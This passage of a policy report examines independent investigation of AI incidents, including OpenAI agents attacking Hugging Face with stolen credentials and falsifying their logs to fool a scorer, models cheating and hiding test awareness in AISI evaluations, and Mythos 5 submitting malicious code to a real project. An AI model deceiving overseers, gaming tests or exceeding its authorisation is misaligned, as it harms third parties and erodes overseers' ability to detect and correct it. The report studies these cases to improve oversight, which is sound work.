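- It described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- It looked for agents that had considered alerting a human and returned ten, of which the investigators accepted between three and six.
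- An early search for deception missed the falsified passages. A later search designed to find them identified 96 transcripts but still missed some, including the one from the agent that had started the message board.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI agent review the case, it suggested that Sol's summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

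The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have. They were especially worried that reading about agents helping one another could make Sol more likely to do the same.

Some of the AI-assisted work was easy to check. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from clock readings that the agents happened to come across. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each one. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates also broadly matched the exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.

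There were no known answers to check Sol's judgements about motives against, so the report's timeline is more reliable than its account of why agents acted as they did. This matters most for the fairly reassuring finding that, in the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about altering their transcripts were always trying to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak evidence of agents trying to avoid detection by people, though an overly sympathetic reading of the transcripts could have missed stronger evidence. Even so, Common Dreams goes beyond what the investigators found when it describes the agents as hiding their behavior from OpenAI's human workers.

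Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the idea of using AI to counter rogue AI "just got a real-world test, and came up short". Using AI to read the logs had more mixed results. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that they couldn't have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. Having another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts would improve the method. Dai and colleagues found that models differ a lot in which altered logs they flag, so people could look more closely where the models disagree.

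The outsiders' record-keeping was also imperfect. They list several searches from their first visit "and some other sweeps we no longer recall". They added some anecdotes after leaving OpenAI's premises, when they could no longer check them against the transcripts. For one of these, they couldn't confirm whether an agent had carried out the experiment it was planning. Evaluators who can read logs only on site should record every search they run and be allowed to take that record with them.

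### How this compared with what METR had asked for

METR had set out in July what a proper investigation of such an incident would need. The Decoder's summary of that list makes it possible to compare the two:

| What METR wanted in July | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model |
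| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data, for example to see how often similar incidents had happened in training | None |
| For a deeper inquiry, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how behavior changes | None |
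| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, within three weeks |

The investigators had good access to transcripts and interviews, which show what happened, but almost none of the access they needed to find out why. METR had also wanted investigators to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes, but the agreement included neither question.

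One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they followed requests from strangers on a message board. This is plausible, and searching the training data would have been a good way to start testing it, but that search was out of scope. OpenAI looked at training in its own report and found that unintended communication "rose sharply over the course of training" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but the public has only OpenAI's word for this.

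Deactivating the main model was an understandable precaution after such an attack, but it prevented the most direct test of any explanation, which was to change the instructions or remove the impossible tasks and see whether the agents still cheated.

METR had accepted in July that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts more quickly, and the August report is best read as the result of one. OpenAI published its own report the same day. The investigators hadn't seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job, so having two reports doesn't mean that one confirms the other.

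Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the specific prompt it gave the agents, which matters because a careless instruction could have encouraged the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended vulnerability and warned them that they would fail if they used another method.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics say METR's investigation wasn't independent. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, had to agree to the questions, supplied all the transcripts and could redact anything non-public. It also provided the computing credits and will decide whether to invite METR back after the next incident. Critics argue that hardly any other industry would call this independent, and that OpenAI gets the good publicity of an outside investigation without submitting to a real one. They also object that the dates excluded the later attack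 on OpenAI's own systems, which may have been more dangerous than the one on Hugging Face. *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better ‘hugging face’ investigation*, by Arnold and Llerena in the Guardian, calls for an agency that can investigate AI incidents fully.

METR concedes that its reliance on good relationships with developers influenced the report, as it had in the four-company pilot. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent" and praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and providing more data when asked.

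OpenAI invited the investigators in voluntarily, and another company that saw the headlines about 700 attacking agents might decide to keep its logs to itself. That concern is reasonable, but it would apply to any unwelcome finding, so it can't be a reason to soften one. Readers also can't tell how much the softening changed the report. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They could have let readers judge the effect by publishing OpenAI's comments, or at least a list of the changes it asked for.

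The published findings are some evidence against the charge of a whitewash. The investigators reported that hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, many recognized it was outside their task, and some falsified their logs. The agreement also let the investigators speak for themselves. Four days after publication, Cotra expanded a personal essay arguing that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, a much more alarming judgement than any of the seven questions called for. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified in writing to the US Senate about the incident in September.

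OpenAI controlled what the investigators could ask much more than it controlled what they concluded. The investigators' account of July 7–13 is fairly trustworthy because they tested how complete the evidence was and published the result. The investigation provides no such assurance about the weeks before or the days after, when the agents were inside OpenAI's own systems.

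## How to repeat an evaluation independently

The investigators who read OpenAI's logs could not rerun the main model to test their explanations. Rerunning a model to check a result is one of four different activities that people call replication, so a statement that an outsider "replicated" a safety test means little unless the outsider says which one they did.

| Kind | What the outsider does | Errors it can catch | What it needs |
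|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Grades the original transcripts again | Faulty graders, miscounts, runs dropped without good reason | Every transcript, including excluded runs; the scoring rules; any judge model and its instructions |
| Rerun | Runs the same test on the same checkpoint | Lucky or hand-picked results, falsified transcripts, unreported settings | The checkpoint, prompts, tools, safeguards and settings; a computing budget |
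| Rebuild | Writes the test again from its description | Results that depend on a quirk of the original code, or on tasks the model had memorized | A full description; the checkpoint; people who can write and check new tasks |
| Different method | Tests the same claim in another way | A test that doesn't measure what the claim is about | A precisely worded claim; access to the model or to records of its use |

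Rescoring existing transcripts is the easiest method, and it doesn't require the model. For example, an outsider with the transcripts could have found the faulty grader that Anthropic discovered in its Cybench hacking tests. But the outsider has to trust the transcripts. Rerunning the test removes that need, although it repeats every flaw in the test's design, so a broken grader would give the developer and the outsider the same wrong score.

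The more an outsider's test differs from the developer's, the more a matching result supports the original finding and the less a conflicting result counts against it. Suppose a model solved 12 of a developer's 40 hacking challenges but only 3 of the 40 that an outsider wrote from the developer's description. The model may have seen the original challenges in training, or the new ones may just be harder. If it had solved 12 of the new ones too, both problems would be less likely.

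Another method would not need the challenges. To check a claim that a model gives novices little help with hacking, an outsider could give the model to some novices and not to others, then compare how far each group gets.

### What to keep for a rerun

A product name can cover more than one checkpoint, so it is not enough to identify the model tested. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports on two rounds of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. About a month after Claude Mythos Preview came out, AISI tested a newer checkpoint with the same name. It completed a simulated network attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who repeated the April tests on "Mythos Preview" in May could have received the newer checkpoint and wrongly concluded that the April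 results were too low. Developers should therefore record the exact checkpoint tested and keep it available for as long as they cite the results.

The number of attempts allowed per task can greatly change the result. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each try, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An outsider who allowed one try per task would report about 10% where a developer who allowed ten had reported about 65%, and both figures would be correct.

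The token limit on each attempt also affects the result. AISI capped its standard hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens, but it has used up to 100 million in experiments and says recent models benefit most from a higher limit. An outsider who can't afford as many tokens will tend to measure the same model as less capable.

Developers should also record the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words. Even with randomness set to zero, a model's answers vary slightly because of how its host groups requests. Two faithful reruns will produce different transcripts, so the outsider has to compare how often each result occurs.

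Finally, the outsider needs the list of excluded runs and the rule for excluding them. Otherwise they may keep runs the developer would have excluded.

### What evaluators are asked to disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things a developer should report about its tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. They cover the threat behind each test, how the test was built and graded, how the developer drew out the model's best performance (elicitation), the scores, a human or other baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results. Each item scores one point, half a point or zero.

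For full credit on the interpretation item, a report has to state which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement about it in the report.

STREAM rates only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test can earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues also note that even a very detailed report may not make a rerun possible, because the model version or the test may be private. The checklist has no separate item for excluded runs.

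Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have followed it. The best-documented tests met these shares of the applicable items, at least in part:

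| Report | Items met for its best-documented test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports fully described elicitation, so nobody could have faithfully rerun their tests from the reports alone. None included an example question or specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

Government institutes from nine countries and the EU have since written guidance for evaluators in general. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, posted by its Canadian member, asks evaluators to disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. It says the public should get enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need every detail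 of a weakness to fix it.

The Canadian post recommends withholding hazardous questions, working methods for bypassing safeguards, and part of any test set that might leak into training data. Withholding part of a test set also helps with replication, because an impartial body can later run the unpublished questions and see whether the model does worse on them.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to keep full logs, including those of any AI judge, and to record the model version, host, prompts, settings and an identifier for the exact version of the test code. It also tells them to label each run as debugging, development or final, and to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, typically 20–30% of the total.

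The guide recommends checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating big differences, because a host may serve a model in a degraded state. This is a sensible way to find a faulty setup, but it could bias a replication. An outsider who looks for bugs only when the results disagree will tend to get a result closer to the developer's. It would be safer to debug on questions that don't count towards the final score, record every change, and then leave the setup alone.

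The guide covers automated tests of what models know and can do. It leaves out tests of agents and of how a model tends to behave, though many of the most important safety claims rely on them. The law does not make up for this omission, since New York's original RAISE Act bill required records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, but that clause was probably dropped.

### Tests too dangerous to publish

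An outsider can't post weapons prompts online for others to rerun. For claims in the middle disclosure tier, where only approved reviewers see the evidence, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a group of secure hosts: national AI safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and trusted university labs. NeurIPS would choose the host by subject, so claims about pathogens and claims about hacking could go to different hosts.

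In the sample case, the reviewers receive all the prompts and their sources, the AI judge's instructions, the reasons for the danger threshold, and the score for each prompt. They sign a confidentiality agreement, and the host records who opens which files. Reviewers serve three-year terms and step aside if they have worked with the authors in the past five years. In public, they state only whether the evidence is adequate, not whether the model is safe.

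NeurIPS lacks the secure systems and legal agreements this would require, so it remains a proposal. The package would also allow only a partial rescoring unless it included the model's answers. To rerun the evaluation, the host would need the checkpoint and somewhere safe to run it.

UK AISI's experience shows how hard it is to test dangerous capabilities securely. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during one of the institute's hacking tests, and AISI paused its riskiest work. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most testing around October 1, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering the design of its tests. It also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in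 UK cyber test*. A government institute with help from the UK's cybersecurity agency can manage this, but most university labs probably can't. They could run the test on the developer's systems instead, but the developer would then control the logs again.

### Six failures against fourteen

Suppose a developer reports that its agent broke a rule in 6 of 200 runs, or 3%. An outsider reruns the test and finds 14 failures in 200, or 7%. This difference alone isn't enough to conclude that the developer's figure is wrong.

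The usual check starts by assuming that both sides were sampling from the same failure rate. The best estimate of that rate is 20 failures in 400 runs, or 5%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance, is then

√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0218, or 2.2 percentage points.

The observed gap is 4 points, so *z* = 4 ÷ 2.18 ≈ 1.8. By convention, researchers treat chance as an unlikely explanation when *z* is above 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about 7% of the time. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives roughly 10%.

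The developer's 3% failure rate comes from a sample of 200 runs, so it is also subject to chance. If the outsider treats it as the true rate when calculating how surprising 14 failures would be, *z* comes out at 3.3, which overstates the evidence that the two results differ.

The result is no vindication of the developer either. If the true rates really were 3% and 7%, a comparison of 200 runs with 200 would detect the difference only about 45% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time (80% "power"), each side needs

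*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97 + 0.07 × 0.93)]² ÷ 0.04² ≈ 465 runs.

The developer also has to do more runs. If its sample stayed at 200 runs, this test would never get above about 65% power, however many runs the outsider added. A replication contract should therefore require the developer to add runs on request.

The two sides should also agree on the number of runs beforehand. An outsider who sees a *z* of 1.8, adds runs and tests again gets two chances to find a significant difference, which raises the false alarm rate above 5%. The two sides can avoid this by starting again with 465 new runs each.

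These figures assume that both sides used the same checkpoint, settings and scoring rules, and reported every run. They also assume that the runs were independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of failure in another. That assumption is often wrong. Suppose each side's 200 runs were five attempts at each of 40 tasks, the outsider had written new tasks, and attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. *z* would fall to 1.2, and each side would need about 1,020 runs.

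If both sides used the same 40 tasks, they could compare results task by task, which would remove much of the noise. A fault that affects a whole batch of runs, such as an overloaded server, would still distort the comparison.

Before paying for more runs, the outsider should ask about the excluded ones. If the developer had left out eight crashed runs and the agent had broken the rule in all of them, the developer's true count would be 14 in 208, or 6.7%. That would explain nearly the whole gap, and the outsider could find it by rescoring, at almost no cost.

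### Two published comparisons

Clean outside reruns of safety tests are rare, and Reuel and colleagues found few test results of any kind that a second party had also reported. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find what went wrong in laboratory procedures, is a partial exception. SecureBio, which created the test, ran it on two OpenAI models that OpenAI had already tested, and Reed and colleagues compare the results:

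| Tester | Answer format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pick the one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| SecureBio | Pick all the correct answers | 35% | 44% |

SecureBio's format is much harder, so the fall from 59% to 44% doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out.

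On virology troubleshooting, o3 scored no higher than the model before it in OpenAI's version of the test, but nine points higher in SecureBio's. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the ceiling of OpenAI's easier format, which would have hidden the improvement. Rerunning OpenAI's version would probably have produced the same tie, so changing the format was necessary to expose the problem. Still, SecureBio was independent of OpenAI but not of the test, and a third party might have questioned both formats.

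After the July incident at AISI, the roles were reversed, and a developer examined an evaluator's transcripts. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of its 43 runs. The two run counts are consistent if both of Sol's actions happened in the one remaining run.

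They also show how much a denominator can do. The incident rate is 8% of all runs but 21% of Mythos 5's, and both figures come from the same transcripts. (Anthropic may have accepted AISI's selection of runs instead of searching all 43 afresh, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent count would be.)

### Faults that a score hides

UK AISI analyzed 6,390 transcripts of its own hacking tests, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. The pass rates seemed reasonable, with newer models solving more tasks and the best model from each of two developers solving 55% of the tasks at least once.

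The staff first read a sample of failed attempts. Some models had refused to take part, so the staff measured the length of every transcript and found that about 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model had sent most of these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

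The score counted each refusal as a failure to solve the task. If a model refuses in 30% of attempts and solves the task in 28%, it has solved 40% of the attempts in which it didn't refuse, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals. A rerun would have repeated the error, since the model would probably have refused again.

Cheating can push a score the other way. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions or attacked the computer running the test. AISI gave five models 475 runs each. Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of its runs, the lowest rate, and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, the highest, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. By the method above, the difference between those two rates gives a *z* of about 3.1, so it is unlikely to be due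 to chance if the runs were independent.

These are minimum rates, because the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed cases. Asking the models would have worked worse, because their answers didn't reliably disclose cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people review transcripts before it publishes a capability score.

An outsider who rescores a test should read successes as well as failures. If an AI model does most of the reading, people should label a random sample to measure how much the model misses.

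### When a faithful rerun misleads

Suppose the developer and an outside evaluator each run the same test 465 times and both find a failure rate of 3%. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, and it recognized this one in both sets of runs, then 3% understates how often it fails in normal use. Repeating the test more times would make both parties more confident in the 3% figure without correcting it.

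Models now often recognize when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching the transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases of awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by December, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

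Anthropic's own measure is stricter because it counts only transcripts where awareness of a test affected what the model did. Mythos 5.2 reached 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the safety scores.

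*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure called TRACE for deciding how much of a claim still holds. It relies on one quantity, the rate of a behavior in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. An average over both can't reveal this difference, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average, 50%, as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

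The auditor first writes down the exact claim, the behavior it concerns and how to score it. TRACE then has four steps:

1. **Build two versions of the tasks**, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. Independent raters try to tell them apart, which helps to list the cues that give a test away.
2. **Collect signs of recognition**, such as remarks in the model's reasoning and, if the developer allows it, readings of the model's internal activity.
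3. **Run the realistic version** on the same checkpoint and measure the gap. Then remove the cues one at a time to see which ones change the behavior.
4. **Narrow the claim**, and print it next to the original with the reason for the change.

| Verdict | Typical claim | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | "The model can do X" | The claim, for the conditions tested |
| Degraded | "The model does X 3% of the time" | At most a range or a direction |
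| Inverted | "The model does X less than 10% of the time", when tests suppress X enough to hide a breach | The result for tests only |
| Undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the gap | A weakened claim, with a note of the missing evidence |

In one worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 percentage points lower in tests than in real use, the estimated rate in real use is 5 + 20 = 25%, which exceeds the limit even though the model passed the test.

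The 20 points are invented, and the real gap is hard to measure. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply TRACE only to three published cases, none of which includes a matched set of realistic tasks. An auditor may be unable to build such a set if a model can spot nearly every artificial setting. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how Anthropic tried to make test scenarios more realistic by seeding them with its own internal transcripts, but the company concedes that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

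AISI's follow-up to its July incident is close to what TRACE calls for. In the incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project while stating that its maintainer was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from just before that point, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

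After about four such edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet with 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. So the belief that the target was simulated can't fully explain the attack, though someone who read only the original transcript could easily have thought it did.

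Newer models did better, but it is unclear how far to trust the improvement. Opus 5.5 did not attack in these replays, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognized the simulation too often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model but disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the later results.

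Good and bad results therefore deserve different treatment. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also said this when the people involved were real. Good behavior in a test the model recognized is much weaker evidence. In TRACE's terms, the claim "Mythos 5 will sometimes attack despite an instruction not to" is stable for the conditions tested, while the claim "Opus 5.5 will not attack in real use" is undetermined. The developer could still truthfully publish the narrower claim that Opus 5.5 did not attack in simulated replays that it may have recognized as tests.

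## What a legal right of access to logs would have to specify

Outsiders would need a statutory right of access to get evidence from a developer that won't sign a contract. A drafter could borrow from four working systems in other fields. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers study data inside the biggest online platforms. Resident examiners work full-time in the largest US banks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US air accidents, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the firms that audit listed companies.

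### What triggers access

An aircraft operator in the US must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident or, even if nobody is hurt, after certain listed events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. Because these events are listed, the operator has little room to argue that one was minor. A list for AI could include an agent leaving its test environment or getting into somebody else's computers.

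The comparison fails because AI incidents, unlike plane crashes, can go unnoticed. OpenAI took days to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic took months to find one of its own incidents. If access began only when a developer reported an incident, developers would also have a reason not to look for incidents.

A legal right of access should include routine inspections, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. US law already requires this for banks, with a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months (18 for some smaller ones). A frontier developer can release several models in that time, so each release, including one to the developer's own staff, should also trigger access. The regulator needs to be able to request access at other times too, for example after a whistleblower's tip.

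### Who may enter

Ohme and Seiling describe the DSA as the first law to give independent researchers a right to platform data in the public interest. The right covers services with at least 45 million users in the EU. Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator decides who gets access to non-public data. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

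The platform can ask the regulator to change a request only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It must then propose another way to meet the researchers' purpose. An AI statute could copy this rule almost word for word, because it stops the developer from choosing who examines it.

The timetable would be too slow, though. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) gives the regulator 80 working days to decide on an application. The platform then has 15 days to object, and the regulator has 15 days to answer. If the platform asks for mediation and the regulator agrees, that can add 65 working days. With mediation, the total can reach about 33 weeks before access begins, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. A statute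 for AI should require evaluators to be approved in advance, so that only the choice of logs has to be decided after an incident.

The ban on commercial interests makes sense for academic research, but it would also exclude every firm that sells audits. Few people can read these logs well, and many of them work for such firms. A statute could admit them if they have no recent income from the developer whose logs they would read.

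Evaluators need legal protection once they have access. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports wide agreement among workshop speakers that outside evaluators need "safe harbors", which shield good-faith testing from legal threats. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbors, but only for auditors who follow established good practice.

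### Which records and models

The National Bank Act gives an examiner power to examine "all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers under oath. The Act doesn't list which records are covered, so a bank's lawyers can't limit access by reading a list narrowly. The same wording in an AI statute would cover unreleased models, training runs and internal messages about whether to release a model.

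Banks accept this because they can't operate without a charter, and because the examiners are public officials who keep what they read confidential. AI developers need no charter, and their evaluators may be private parties. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It would cover every model, including internal ones, but only the records that bear on a safety claim or an incident. The evaluator should decide which records those are.

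Evaluators can't request records they don't know exist. The DSA rules therefore require each platform to publish a catalogue of its data, and researchers may also request data it omits. A public catalogue of an AI developer's runs would reveal its unreleased projects, so the full catalogue should go only to the regulator and approved evaluators.

### The duty to preserve

After an air accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and the related records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. The operator must also keep its internal documents about the accident. This duty to preserve evidence can begin with the accident because the recorders were already running.

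An AI developer may not have kept any logs, so the statute has to require logging from the start. Unlike a flight recorder, a developer's log is not sealed, so the developer can edit it unless an outsider holds regular checkpoints of it.

Investigators of an AI incident need the model itself, as accident investigators need the wreckage. Those who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to work without the main model involved. A preservation duty should let a developer withdraw a dangerous model from use but require it to keep a copy that investigators can run in isolation.

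### Where and how evaluators read the logs

For sensitive data, a DSA regulator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled system in which researchers analyze data without removing it. Its operator must give each researcher a separate identity, log which data each one views, and supply enough computing power for the project. The platform may not restrict standard analytical tools unless the regulator's request allows it.

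The standard tool for analyzing millions of long transcripts is another AI model. A statute should guarantee evaluators a model with a high usage limit and no hacking filters. Otherwise, a developer could offer only a secure room with a search box. The regulator or a third party, not the developer, should keep the access logs.

### What evaluators may publish

US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release cockpit voice recordings, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that the Board, not the airline, considers relevant to the accident. Bank examiners' findings stay secret, partly because bad news can start a run on a bank. AI developers face no similar danger, so the aviation rule is the better model for access to their logs.

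A right of access needs an exception for dangerous content, since the transcript of a hacking test may contain a working attack. A federal judge in California made a similar exception on December 3, 2026, in lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI wanted to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT under seal. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), the judge allowed it to hide only practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, and one person's name. The rest of the complaints must be made public on December 8. The judge relied on the public's right to see court documents. That right doesn't extend to a regulator's files, so an AI statute would have to create its own presumption of openness.

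Another aviation rule is harder to judge. Litigants cannot use the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. This makes companies more willing to cooperate, but in AI it would also deprive a victim such as Hugging Face of the most authoritative account of what went wrong. Admitting the facts but not the conclusions seems a fair compromise.

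### Penalties for missing or false records

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation. The offense isn't limited to accounting, so it could already apply to someone at an AI company who falsifies a log for that purpose.

But it requires a person who acts knowingly. In the Hugging Face attack, AI agents falsified some of their own logs. An automatic deletion schedule may also destroy evidence without anyone intending it.

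In American civil courts, if a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge may presume that the evidence was unfavorable. An AI statute could treat a safety claim as unsupported whenever the logs behind it are missing or false, regardless of intent. This would be harsh on a developer that loses logs by accident, but the developer could repeat the test.

### Who pays, and who oversees the auditors

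Banks pay for their own examination through assessments based largely on their size, and the agency chooses the examiners. This is better than letting a developer pick and pay its auditor, but it can still go wrong if the agency depends on a few large payers. A US Senate inquiry found that Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had supplied 12–15% of the budget of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress abolished that office two years later. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so each one's share could be even larger. The law should therefore fix the regulator's budget and, if a developer leaves, divide the full amount among the rest. It could also adopt the DSA rule that a platform pays the full cost of any mediation it requests, which discourages platforms from using mediation to stall.

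If private firms do the auditing, somebody has to check their work. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a listed company. Each year the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits more than 100 such companies, and it inspects the others at least every three years. It can fine or bar firms. Only two of its five members may be accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. The Act also prohibits an auditor from selling certain consulting services to a company it audits.

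Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditing firm's accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with detailed standards that the whole profession uses. No such standards exist for deciding whether a model's risk is "low", so an AI overseer would at first have to check simpler things, such as whether the auditor saw all the runs. A drafter should also leave out the PCAOB's rule that inspection findings about defects in a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months, because people could rely on several of the firm's AI audits in that time.

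### Privacy and the ChatGPT logs

Most transcripts of safety tests contain nothing written by customers, so privacy matters more for logs of ordinary use. A safety investigator may need those logs too, for example to check a claim that 90 days of public use produced no serious incidents. The main precedent for access to such logs comes from the copyright case that the New York Times and other news organizations brought against OpenAI.

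In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI asked for reconsideration, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that the company knew of no earlier order for personal information on this scale. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. He found that Wang had sufficiently weighed users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

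The ruling helps someone drafting a right of access because both judges refused to make one side depend on the other's search of the logs. OpenAI then used privacy to withhold the same evidence, delivering the conversations in December with over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*, report that Wang told the company to redo the redactions quickly and remove less.

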